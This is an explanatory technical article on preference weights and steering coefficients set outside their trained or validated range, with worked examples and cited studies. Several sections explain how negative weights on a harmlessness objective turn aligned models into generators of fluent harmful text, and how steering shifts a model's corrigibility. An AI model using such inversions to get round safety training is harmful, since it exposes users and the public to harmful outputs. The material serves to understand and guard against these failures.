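# Preference weights and steering coefficients outside their trained or tested range

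## What are preference weights and steering coefficients, and when is one out of range?

Preference weights and steering coefficients are numbers that change how an AI system behaves without retraining it. A preference weight sets how much one goal counts against another, for example how far a chatbot should favour being helpful over being harmless. A steering coefficient sets how hard to push a model's internal state in some direction, for example towards flattery or away from it. Whoever controls the input can enter −3 or 50 as easily as 0.5, but the developers trained and tested the system on a limited set of values, and an input outside that set is out of range.

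### Objectives, rewards and weights

An objective is one thing that a system should do well. An assistant might have two, helpfulness and harmlessness. Training requires a score, called the reward, for how well a response does on each objective. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness for each pair of answers, so each objective can have its own reward model. The usual assumption is that the difference between two answers' rewards predicts which one a rater will choose. The probability that the rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

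A preference weight vector w combines the two rewards into one score, so that answers can be compared overall. It contains one number per objective, which sets how much that objective counts. Suppose w = (0.7, 0.3), with helpfulness first. A detailed but slightly risky answer with rewards of 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. A cautious answer with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5 scores 0.8, so the detailed answer ranks higher. If the user swaps the weights to (0.3, 0.7), the scores become −0.1 and 1.2, and the cautious answer ranks higher.

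Both of those vectors lie in the preference simplex, the set of weight vectors with nonnegative entries that sum to one. With two objectives, the simplex is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and with three it is a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one objective.

The total of the weights matters in training, even though doubling every weight leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, because developers rarely maximise the weighted reward alone. They also subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is the model before preference training (a "policy" is a model seen as something that chooses actions, here the next words). The KL penalty strength, β, sets how heavily departures count. Zhou and colleagues explain that the penalty preserves variety in the text and keeps the model from raising its reward by producing lower-quality text. Weights of (1.4, 0.6) have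 the same proportions as (0.7, 0.3), but they double the reward while the penalty stays the same.

### Where the numbers enter

There are four places where someone can set such a number at run time.

Preference weights can be the input to a preference-conditioned policy, a single model that learns to act well for every weight vector in the simplex. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model is typically trained. Training draws a new weight vector for each episode (one run at the task), gives it to the model, and uses the same weights to combine the several rewards into one. In a language model, the vector can simply be text. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) puts it at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". A user can also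 type 150% or −50%, and the model will produce some answer.

Developers can also train one model per objective and combine the models' predictions during generation. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this multi-objective decoding. At each step, every model gives a probability to each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The system raises each probability to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results for each candidate, and picks the candidate with the largest product. Suppose the helpful model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.2, while the harmless model gives them 0.1 and 0.6. With weights of 0.7 for the helpful model and 0.3 for the harmless one, the products are about 0.35 for A and 0.28 for B, so the system picks A. Swapping the weights changes the products to about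 0.17 and 0.43, so it picks B. The same arithmetic works equally well with a weight of −1 or 4.

Another way to combine the same models, which takes less computation, is to mix their parameters, the learned numbers inside each network, into a single set: θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂. This method, called rewarded soups, requires models with the same architecture and the same starting point. Weights of (0.7, 0.3) give a model seven tenths of the way along the straight line from the harmless model to the helpful one. Weights of (1.5, −0.5) give a model on the same line, past the helpful one by half the distance between the two. Extending the line past either model is called parameter extrapolation.

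The last place is inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations and written h. A steering vector v is a direction in those activations associated with a behaviour or concept. A common way to find one is to run two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations over each set, and subtract one mean from the other. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) illustrates this with safe and malicious prompts. At run time the system replaces h with h + αv, where α, the steering coefficient, can be any real number in this definition. A positive value pushes towards the concept, a negative value pushes away from it, and zero has no effect.

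Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their vectors from pairs of multiple-choice questions that differed only in the final answer letter. One letter matched the behaviour and the other matched its opposite. One behaviour was corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let people change the system. In Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = −1.

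The effect of a given α depends on the length of v, the layers that receive v and the model, so a coefficient of 2 in one system may push as strongly as 30 in another. "Steering" also has a second meaning in this literature. Lee and colleagues note that they use it to mean conditioning on a stated preference, without changing the activations.

### Four kinds of out-of-range input

| Input | Example | What is wrong with it |
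|---|---|---|
| A negative entry | (0.8, 0.5, −0.3) for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness | Harmlessness now counts against a response |
| An entry above one | (1.5, −0.5) | Helpfulness counts for more than the whole |
| A total other than one | (0.7, 0.7), or (70, 30) | The entries no longer divide up a fixed whole |
| A coefficient larger than tested, or of opposite sign | α = 30 where tests support up to 10; α = −5 where tests covered only positive values | Nobody has established how the model behaves there |

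The rows overlap. If the entries sum to one, an entry above one forces another to be negative, so (1.5, −0.5) breaks two rules. They are still worth separating because they can come from different mistakes. The vector (70, 30) is probably (0.7, 0.3) written in percentages, and dividing by the total recovers it, whereas the minus sign in (0.8, 0.5, −0.3) may be intentional.

Weights outside the simplex can still have been tested. Shi and colleagues first define their weights on the simplex, then relax the definition to allow negative entries as long as the weights sum to one. They ran their method at (2, −1) and at more extreme weights up to (5, −4).

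### Trained range and validated range

A value can be outside the trained range, the validated range, or both. The trained range is the set of input values used in training. The validated range is the set of values at which someone has measured the system's behaviour and found it acceptable. Testing the system at (5, −4) therefore puts that point in the validated range only if the result is acceptable.

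The trained range of a preference-conditioned policy is nominally the whole simplex, but training may sample some parts of it far more often than others. When Lee and colleagues drew training weights mostly from the middle of the simplex, the model covered the trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness well enough, but its range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness collapsed. Drawing more weights from near the corners restored that range. A vector such as (0.95, 0.05) can therefore be inside the trained range even if it rarely appeared in training.

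A model can ignore the weights and, as De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out, may still score well on the field's standard measures. One of these, expected utility, takes the best outcome for each weight vector from the model's whole set of results, whether or not that vector produced it. Validating a weight input therefore has to include checking that changing the weight changes behaviour in the intended direction.

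In the standard set-up for combining predictions or mixing parameters, each component model trains on a single objective, so the trained range consists only of the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). No training run ever used a weighting such as (0.7, 0.3), so confidence in it has to come from measurement. Shi and colleagues tested eleven weightings, in steps of 0.1, on a task of summarising Reddit posts. Using an untested weighting of 0.75 then relies on the assumption, which seems reasonable, that behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly between 0.7 and 0.8.

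A steering coefficient usually has no trained range, because developers find the vector after training the model without it (at α = 0). The coefficient can only have a validated range, which is often much narrower than the range tried. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports tests of 29 directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, with coefficients from −20 to 20, limits it calls arbitrary. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test held up reasonably well only between −5 and 5.

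Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, show how much the limits depend on the model. They steered five open models along everyday preferences such as budget against luxury, with coefficients from −30 to 30, and looked for the range in which steering did not noticeably damage the text. For Google's gemma-2-9b-it that range was −30 to 30. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was −10 to 10. A coefficient of 30 is therefore usable in one model and three times too large in the other. (The figure for gemma is also the edge of what they tried, so its true limit may lie further out.)

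A range validated for one property may also not be acceptable for another. Anthropic chose the interval from −5 to 5 because the model kept its general abilities within it. But even in that interval, steering more strongly along a direction associated with awareness of gender bias raised the model's score for age bias by 13%. Anyone who states a range should therefore also name the test used to validate it.

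### Who supplies the numbers

Sometimes the user sets the coefficient with a slider. Bo and colleagues gave 14 participants a chatbot with a slider running from −100 to 100 and mapped that scale onto the range they had validated for gemma-2-9b-it, so users could not drag the slider out of range. This protection depends on the mapping, which someone has to redo for each model. Some preferences run in only one direction, such as from neutral to fond of seafood. A sensible scale for these starts at zero, so any negative value is out of range.

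Developers who call a model through an API may not be limited by a slider. They can send a vector or coefficient directly, and some will deliberately send negative values to suppress a behaviour or to see what happens.

Software can also choose the coefficient. Bo and colleagues tried two designs. One asked the user to compare pairs of answers produced at different coefficients, then moved the coefficients towards the preferred answer by averaging. Averaging cannot take a coefficient outside the interval where it began, but it can still settle on a value that doesn't suit the user. For one participant it settled at −75, strongly towards budget options, and the participant then kept asking for designer goods. The other design detected dissatisfaction in the user's messages and added a correction to the coefficient each time. These corrections can accumulate, so a user who complains often enough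 could push the coefficient past any limit unless another part of the program caps it.

Converting between scales can also put a value out of range. Lee and colleagues describe Bone Soups, a variant of parameter mixing that trains its component models on skewed blends of objectives and then converts the user's weights into mixing coefficients. Suppose two models are trained at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the conversion is linear. A user's request for (1, 0) is in range, since it is a corner of the simplex, but it requires mixing coefficients of about 1.33 and −0.33, which are out of range.

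Some out-of-range numbers come from bugs. A program might send percentages where the model expects fractions, skip the step that makes the weights sum to one, flip a sign, or keep the old coefficient after an engineer replaces Gemma with Qwen. The model receives the same number whether a researcher chose it or a bug produced it.

Two questions remain. The first is how a real system behaves when it receives such a number. The second is what the system should do with it. It could clip the number, which means replacing it with a permitted value and carrying on. It could reject the number and return an error. Or it could accept only numbers in a certified range, which is one where someone has shown, by proof or statistical test, that a stated property holds across the whole range.

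## What does an out-of-range weight ask for?

If someone sets the harmlessness weight to −1 and the model gives a dangerous answer, the model may have malfunctioned, or it may have done what the weight specified. To tell which, it helps to compare the model with an imagined system that perfectly optimises any weighted sum of rewards, including sums with negative or very large weights. The weights specify whatever that system would do. If a real system does something else, the difference comes from its training or from how it applies the weights.

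### The best policy for a given set of weights

The perfect system has to balance the weighted reward against the KL penalty. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy π, it is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that π produces, where π_ref is the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Writing w·r(y) for the weighted score of response y, the system looks for the policy that maximises

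average of w·r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The solution is

π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(w·r(y)/β).

A response's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(score/β), then divided by Z, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities sum to one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives this form for a single reward, and a weighted sum of rewards is itself a single reward.

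Substituting the definition of π_w turns the quantity being maximised into β log Z − β × KL(π, π_w). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π_w. The proof requires β to be positive, but the weights needn't be positive or sum to one. A weight vector of (2, −1) therefore has a best policy, just as (0.5, 0.5) does.

For a real language model nobody can compute Z, because it runs over every possible piece of text. It is easy if there are only four responses. Suppose a user asks how to replace a roof tile, and the model can give one of these answers, scored for helpfulness and then harmlessness:

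- A (0.7, 0.7) explains the job and spends some of its length on how to avoid falling.
- B (1, 0) explains the job fully and doesn't mention safety.
- C (0, 1) tells the user to hire a roofer.
- D (0.9, −1) explains the job almost as fully as B and recommends an unsafe way of getting onto the roof.

D is worse than B on both scores. Let the reference policy give each answer a probability of 25%, and let β = 1. The formula then gives these probabilities:

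| Weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 32% | 26% | 26% | 15% |
| (1, 1) | 39% | 26% | 26% | 9% |
| (1, 0) | 25% | 33% | 12% | 30% |
| (2, 0) | 22% | 40% | 5% | 33% |
| (2, −1) | 8% | 28% | 1% | 63% |
| (−1, 2) | 20% | 4% | 75% | 1% |

At (1, 0), an ordinary corner of the preference simplex, the system gives the unsafe answer 30% of the time, more often than the reference policy does. Harmlessness has no weight there, and D is nearly as helpful as B. A weight of zero therefore already makes the system ignore harmlessness completely. Someone who enters −1 hoping to switch off the caution has asked the system to go further and count harm as a benefit.

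### Multiplying every weight by the same number

Multiplying every weight by a positive number c doesn't change which response is best, but it changes the probabilities. The exponent becomes c × w·r(y)/β, which equals w·r(y)/(β/c), so the effect is the same as dividing the KL penalty strength β by c.

In the example, doubling (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) raises the probability of A from 32% to 39%, a mild change that most people would call an improvement. If a program sends the weights as percentages, (50, 50), the effective β is a hundredth of what the developers chose, and the system gives answer A practically every time. Shrinking the weights towards zero moves the system back towards the reference policy.

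Someone who sees only which response is best cannot detect the change of scale. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a study of inferring a system's reward from its behaviour, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that different rewards can lead to exactly the same optimal policy. Here (0.5, 0.5) and (50, 50) have the same best response, and only the spread of the other responses distinguishes them.

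Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use the equivalence to change β without retraining. They take the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities) from a reference model and a model aligned with some β, then add λ times the aligned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's. The result approximates a model trained with a penalty of β/λ. It is only approximate because the method works token by token, while the formula applies to whole responses. At λ = 2 the coefficients are 2 and −1. The −1 applies to the reference model, so no objective has changed direction, even though the coefficients look like an out-of-range weight vector. Liu and colleagues explain that a λ above one only means a weaker penalty. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to reproduce the same combination,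 which avoids running two models at once.

They also checked the approximation against models retrained from scratch. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, they started from a model trained with β = 0.1 and tried values of λ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. Another language model judged which summaries were better. The combined and retrained models generally performed alike, even for λ above one. Weakening the penalty improved on the original model, so a larger scale isn't bad in itself, and the developers' first choice of β was too cautious here.

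There is a limit, though, because the reward measures only part of what people want. In another of their experiments, the model had to rewrite a list of arguments as natural prose without adding anything. At λ = 2 it invented less than at very low values, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and began to lose coherence. Ziegler and colleagues tried the extreme case by training a model to write text with positive sentiment with no penalty at all. One result included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Their reward covered only sentiment, and they had relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A very large weight therefore pushes the model toward a high score at the expense of everything the score leaves out.

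Multi-objective decoding raises each component model's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Every component model already contains the reference policy, π_ref, as a factor, so the product contains π_ref raised to the power of w₁ + w₂. With weights of (0.7, 0.7), that power would be 1.4. The product matches the formula for the best policy only if the weights sum to one, which is why Shi and colleagues kept that condition when they dropped the rule against negative weights.

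When negative weights are allowed, weights that sum to one can still differ in scale. For example, (2, −1) and (5, −4) both have a sum of one, but the weights in the second pair are much larger in magnitude, and the probability of D rises from 63% with the first pair to 97% with the second.

Dividing the weights by their total is also unsafe as a general fix. It works for (50, 50), but the total of (1, −2) is −1, so dividing by it gives (−1, 2), which reverses every preference. D goes from the best answer to the worst, and C from the worst to the best. For (1, −1), the total is zero, so we can't divide by it.

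### What negative weights select

In the example, the score of B minus the score of D is 0.1w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is the weight on helpfulness and w₂ is the weight on harmlessness. This is positive for every vector in the simplex, so no simplex weights can make D the best choice. The same holds for any response that is worse than some alternative on every objective. This guarantee is valuable because nobody has to inspect the responses to know that it holds, but it depends on the weights being nonnegative. D scores higher than B once w₂ is negative and more than a tenth the size of w₁.

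At (2, −1), D is the best choice, with a probability of 63%, up from 30% at (1, 0). Almost all of the rise comes from changing the second weight from 0 to −1. Doubling the weight on helpfulness alone, from (1, 0) to (2, 0), raises D only to 33%.

If we plot each answer as a point, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, the four points are the corners of a four-sided shape. A policy that chooses among the answers at random has average scores in this shape, so the shape contains every achievable outcome. If β is close to zero, so that the penalty hardly matters, the best policy for w has average scores at the point furthest in the direction of w.

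Nonnegative weights point up, right, or somewhere between, so they pick out points on the upper-right boundary, which runs from C through A to B. This boundary is the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no score can rise without another falling. (If a weight is zero, ties can let in points off the front.) Vectors with a negative weight point in other directions and pick out other edges. For example, (2, −1) points right and down, and leads to D.

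When the weights sum to one, C is the best response while the weight on helpfulness is below 0.3, A is best from 0.3 to 0.7, B is best from 0.7 to about 1.11, and D is best beyond that. The best response does not change at the edge of the simplex, so weights of (1.05, −0.05) still select B. C remains best however negative the weight on helpfulness becomes. At (−1, 2), the system tells the user to hire a roofer 75% of the time, which is unhelpful but safe. How bad a negative weight is therefore depends on which objective has it and which responses it can select, and the system cannot determine either from the number.

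The example also shows that behaviour can change suddenly at some weights and hardly at all between them. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in real language models, comparing responses at different weights on two objectives, answer quality and safety. For one prompt, the response at (0.5, 0.5) was nearly identical to the one at (0, 1), while the response at about (0.70, 0.30) was clearly different. Evenly spaced tests can miss these changes, and the problem is harder to fix outside the simplex, where the range to test has no natural limit.

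Kim and colleagues also note that the best achievable objective (the weighted score minus any penalty) is a convex function of the weights, which means that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The line between the best values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) is therefore an upper limit for every weight vector in between. Beyond either end, the extended line becomes a lower limit, so the corner values no longer limit how high the objective can go. In the example, without the penalty, the best value is 1 at both corners, so it can't exceed 1 anywhere in the simplex, and at (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.7. At (2, −1) the line guarantees only that the value is at least 1, and it is actually 2.8: 1.8 from D's helpfulness, which counts double, and 1 from counting its harm as a gain.

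### Two reversed signs

The two best-known cases of a reversed sign happened during training or configuration, not when a user entered a weight at run time. They are still useful here because in each case the optimiser worked well on the wrong objective.

The first was an accident at OpenAI, which Ziegler and colleagues described in 2019. They were training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way, using a reward model based on human choices. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. They would normally have expected incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language. It produced fluent text that scored as badly as possible, which is what the formula gives for a weight of −1.

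The instructions had told the human labellers to treat sexually explicit or offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if their tone was positive. That put explicit text at the bottom of the scale, and the model soon wrote only explicit text, rather than merely sad text, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep while the bug ran, and found out only when training had finished. They suggested that labellers should have had a way to stop the run, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt a production line.

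This shows a general difficulty with negative weights. People design a reward by thinking about which outputs should score highest. The lowest-scoring outputs are whatever they most wanted to discourage, which may have little to do with the everyday opposite of the objective's name. The reward model may also be less accurate for those outputs. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations, so the labels didn't rank the other three.

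The second reversal was deliberate. A drug-discovery company wanted to show an arms-control conference how its tools could be misused, so it changed its design software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the software proposed tens of thousands of highly toxic designs within hours, though nobody made any of them.

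### When a negative weight is legitimate

The simplest legitimate use of a negative weight is to correct for an objective scored in the wrong direction. Suppose the second score in the example measured harmfulness, so that D had 1 and C had −1. Weights of (0.5, −0.5) on helpfulness and harmfulness would then mean the same as (0.5, 0.5) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The minus sign is correct, but it is better to reverse the score itself, so that every objective runs from bad to good and any later negative weight may indicate a mistake.

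A negative weight is the wrong tool if only some of the data point in the wrong direction. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call reversed judgements "ubiquitous" in human feedback and estimate the chance of a reversal separately for each comparison. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to score human judgements and reversed those it scored as wrong, which were 25% of the judgements in a dataset of assistant conversations and 20% in a dataset of summaries. Training on the corrected conversations raised the new model's win rate against its starting point from 51.0% to 55.7%, but for summaries the rate rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%. If a quarter of the labels really are wrong, a weight of −1 on the whole objective would correct that quarter but reverse the three quarters that were right.

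Sometimes the whole reward model is inverted and scores bad answers above good ones. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven other domains. With such a model, a weight of +1 for harmlessness rewards harm, even though the weight vector is in the simplex and would pass any range check. A negative weight would correct this only where the inversion is complete, and would do damage wherever the model still scores answers correctly. Replacing the reward model is safer. Scoring a few answers already known to be good or bad should reveal a simple reversal before anyone relies on the weights.

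Negative weights can also express an ordinary preference about style. If one objective is humour, a weight of zero means that the user doesn't care whether the answer is funny, and a negative weight means that the user would rather it wasn't, which seems reasonable for a letter of condolence. It is still necessary to check which answers the reward model scores lowest, since they might be failed jokes rather than serious writing. People who find a model too cautious usually want fewer needless refusals, so a smaller positive weight on harmlessness, or a separate objective that penalises such refusals, would suit them better than a negative weight.

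Finally, a researcher may want bad outputs on purpose, for example to test whether a filter catches them. Shi and colleagues point out that negative weights let their method optimise for the opposite of a reward without first training an unsafe model, and their measured outputs did become more harmful as the weight on safety fell. This is possible because, under the formula, anyone can compute the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, from an aligned model's probability divided by the reference model's, and then reverse it.

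Such outputs may still make a poor test set. A strong negative weight concentrates the system on the few responses that score worst, as it did in the 2019 accident, where the model produced only one kind of offensive text. A filter could catch all of that text and miss most other kinds of harm. A smaller negative weight, or a larger β, keeps more variety, and the researcher can then discard the harmless outputs.

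## What happens when separately aligned models are combined with weights below zero or above one?

The outcome depends on whether the weights are applied to the models' predictions or to their parameters. Shi and colleagues combined a model tuned for helpfulness with one tuned for safety, using weights as extreme as 5 and −4. When they combined the models' predictions, the text stayed mostly fluent but became more harmful. Mixing the models' parameters with the same weights produced a single word repeated to the end of the answer.

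### How the predictions combine

Multi-objective decoding raises each model's probability for a candidate token to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the candidate with the largest product. Developers start every model from the same reference policy and train each with the same KL penalty strength β. The models must all be in memory at once and divide text into the same tokens.

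In practice, a program adds up the weighted log-probabilities, which ranks the candidates in the same order. A negative weight turns an addition into a subtraction, so the procedure still runs.

Weights of (5, −4) give π₁⁵/π₂⁴, where π₁ is the helpful model's probability and π₂ is the safe model's. This equals π₁ × (π₁/π₂)⁴, which is the helpful model's probability multiplied by the fourth power of the ratio between the two probabilities.

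Suppose the helpful model gives a common token a probability of 0.6 and a rare token 0.01, while the safe model gives them 0.4 and 0.001. The products are then:

| Weights | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| (2, −1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (3, −2) | 1.35 | 1 |
| (4, −3) | 2.03 | 10 |
| (5, −4) | 3.04 | 100 |

From weights of (4, −3) onwards, the system picks a token to which the helpful model gives only a 1% chance. The negative weight favors this token because the safe model gives it a tenth of that probability. Safety training may have suppressed the token because it is harmful, in which case the system is doing what the weights specify. But the safe model may also have lowered its probability for a reason unrelated to safety, and the combined score is the same in either case.

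### When the weights do not sum to one

All the weights in that table sum to one. For other totals the rule needs a correction, which follows from the formula for the best policy in the previous section. Each component model is πᵢ ∝ π_ref × exp(rᵢ/β), so the ratio πᵢ/π_ref is proportional to exp(rᵢ/β). The best policy for w contains π_ref once, multiplied by each of these ratios raised to its weight:

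π_w ∝ π_ref × (π₁/π_ref)^w₁ × (π₂/π_ref)^w₂ = π_ref^(1 − w₁ − w₂) × π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂.

Liu and colleagues derive this for any number of rewards and any real weights. The exponent on π_ref is zero only when the weights sum to one, so the plain product is correct only in that case.

With weights of (1, 1), the helpful model might give token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.2, the harmless model 0.1 and 0.6, and the reference model 0.1 and 0.5. The plain product is 0.06 for A and 0.12 for B, so the system picks B. But the correct exponent on the reference model is −1, and dividing by its probabilities gives 0.6 for A and 0.24 for B, so A should win. The plain product favors B only because it counts B's high probability under the reference model twice.

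Leaving π_ref out of the product is a worse mistake when the weights sum to zero. With weights (1, −1), the product is then just π₁/π₂. A token with a probability of one in a million in the first model and one in a hundred million in the second scores 100, while a sensible token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores only 1.5. The correct formula multiplies this ratio by π_ref, which is normally small enough for the absurd token to rule it out.

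Whether a negative weight works also depends on the penalty used in training. Shi and colleagues derive similar rules for penalties other than the usual KL divergence. If the penalty is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the model, a token's score is 1/(w₁/π₁ + w₂/π₂). A negative weight that works in another version of the method can make this denominator zero or negative, and then the score can't be a probability. Their published code for this version takes the logarithm of each weight, which returns "not a number" for a negative weight.

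### The test with negative weights

Shi and colleagues trained two versions of Alpaca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 10,000 comparisons from BeaverTails. In this dataset, people judged separately which of two answers was better and which was safer. One version learned from the "better" judgements and the other from the "safer" ones. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without first building a reward model.

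They then combined the two models' predictions on 200 prompts, with answers of up to 200 tokens. Two existing reward models scored the answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Higher scores are better on both scales.

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (3, −2) | (4, −3) | (5, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 7.28 | 7.45 | 8.59 | 8.68 | 7.49 |
| Harmlessness score | −8.26 | −11.96 | −13.47 | −13.78 | −14.88 |

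Harmlessness fell at every step, by 6.62 points in total. More than half of that drop came in the first step, from (1, 0) to (2, −1). This fits the four-answer example in the previous section, where the unsafe answer's probability rose most when the weight on harmlessness first went below zero.

Helpfulness rose by 1.4 points up to (4, −3) and then lost most of that gain at (5, −4), even though its weight was highest there. If the models were exact optima and the system sampled from their exact combination, the weighted total of the two scores would be constrained, but helpfulness alone could still fall because the system might trade some of it for more harm. A simpler explanation is that the language itself was probably starting to break down, since the one answer that Shi and colleagues print for (5, −4) contains misspellings and odd phrases.

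Both weights changed at every step, so the results can't separate the effect of a larger weight on helpfulness from that of a negative weight on harmlessness. Shi and colleagues report no error bars for these scores, and the difference between 8.59 and 8.68 is too small to interpret. The scores also come from reward models, which may be unreliable on strange text. Still, the fall in harmlessness is large and consistent, and the printed answers to a dangerous request are in line with it.

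None of this requires a model trained to be harmful, because the safe model's probabilities already indicate which answers to avoid. Anyone can read those probabilities in an openly released model and reverse the preference. Users of a hosted system usually can't see the full probabilities, but if the operator lets them set the weights, they can get the same effect by entering a negative one.

### The same weights applied to parameters

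Shi and colleagues also used these weights to mix the parameters of the same two models. In the answers they print to one dangerous request, the mixed model was still fluent at (2, −1), but at (3, −2), (4, −3) and (5, −4) it repeated one word until it reached the length limit. They give no scores for the mixed models, so the comparison rests on these answers and their statement that mixing parameters fails to generate meaningful responses with such weights.

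The two methods respond differently because adding log-probabilities adds rewards, at least in theory, whereas extrapolating parameters has no such guarantee (a later section explains why). The method that "works" is the more dangerous one here, because a fluent harmful answer looks normal to any monitor that checks only whether the text is coherent. The other failure, a single repeated word, is useless but harmless, and an operator would notice it at once. An operator therefore can't tell from the weights alone which failure to expect.

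### How errors grow

The formula assumes that each model is the exact optimum for its own objective, which no trained model is. Suppose that model i's log-probability for a response differs from the ideal by eᵢ, and that no error exceeds L in either direction. The weighted sum of log-probabilities is then off by w₁e₁ + w₂e₂, which can be as large as

L × (|w₁| + |w₂|).

If each model's log score for a response is off by at most L, the combined log score is off by at most L times the sum of the absolute weights. This limit is L when the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, 3L at (2, −1), and 9L at (5, −4). If L is 0.5, a response's score before normalisation can be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 in the first case and about 90 in the last.

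That is the worst case, in which the helpful model's probability is too high and the safe model's is too low. If both are too high by the same amount, most of the error cancels, leaving 5L − 4L = L. Models trained from the same starting point probably share some errors. If the errors are instead independent and of similar size, extrapolating to (5, −4) makes the typical error √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4, times that of one model, while averaging the models at (0.5, 0.5) reduces it to about 0.7 times.

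Negative weights also magnify errors in very low probabilities, which would otherwise hardly matter. With positive weights, a token usually gets a small product if either model assigns it a very low probability, so it makes little difference whether that probability is 0.001 or 0.0005. With a weight of −4, halving the probability multiplies the product by 16. The models' log-probabilities are likely to be least accurate for such tokens, because the training data contains few examples of them in context.

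Shi and colleagues prove a bound on how much these errors can reduce the combined policy's objective. They assume that every log-probability is within L of the ideal, and that the KL divergence from the reference policy to each trained or ideal model is at most C. The objective then falls short of its best possible value by at most 2 × exp(C) × L, in units of β. The theorem's statement puts no condition on the weights, but its proof requires them to be nonnegative and sum to one, because one step relies on π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ never being larger than w₁π₁ + w₂π₂. With weights of (2, −1) and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 2.5 and the sum is 0.9, so the published bound doesn't cover the negative-weight test.

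A simpler argument does give a bound for every weight vector. If each unnormalised log-probability is off by at most L × (|w₁| + |w₂|), the logarithm of the normalising total is off by at most the same amount, so each final log-probability is off by at most twice that. The shortfall, in units of β, is the KL divergence from the combined policy to the best one. This divergence is an average of the differences in final log-probability, so it is also at most 2L × (|w₁| + |w₂|), which is 2L in the simplex and 18L at (5, −4).

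Even a very small bound at (5, −4) would show only that the system closely follows an objective that rewards harm, not that the system is safe. The bounds also apply to probabilities over whole responses, but the real system chooses one token at a time, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge can make the results worse.

### Coefficients above one with a single aligned model

Decoding-time realignment, the method for changing β without retraining, gives an aligned model the coefficient λ and the reference model 1 − λ. At λ = 5 the coefficients are 5 and −4, as in the most extreme test above, but the −4 applies to the reference model, so no objective changes sign. The error limit for the log-probabilities before normalisation is also lower, at 5L instead of 9L, because the reference model is exact by definition and only the aligned model contributes error.

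As the previous section described, another language model judged the realigned summaries to be about as good as those of retrained models, even for λ above one. Liu and colleagues also took pairs of summaries that people had compared, and checked how often each model gave the preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token. On this measure, the realigned and retrained models were close for small λ, but the gap grew as λ increased. In their appendix, they conclude that the method is not a good approximation for λ above one.

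The two results are compatible. The judge saw only text that the models generated, while the pairs could include text that the models would rarely generate, where their log-probabilities may be less accurate. These tests therefore give some support for generating text at λ = 2, but much less for using the model's probabilities, for example to rank existing answers.

An accurate approximation of retraining can still make the output worse. In a small test, Liu and colleagues rewarded a summarising model only for writing summaries with a length between 40 and 50. As λ rose, both the realigned and the retrained models earned more reward, but their summaries got worse.

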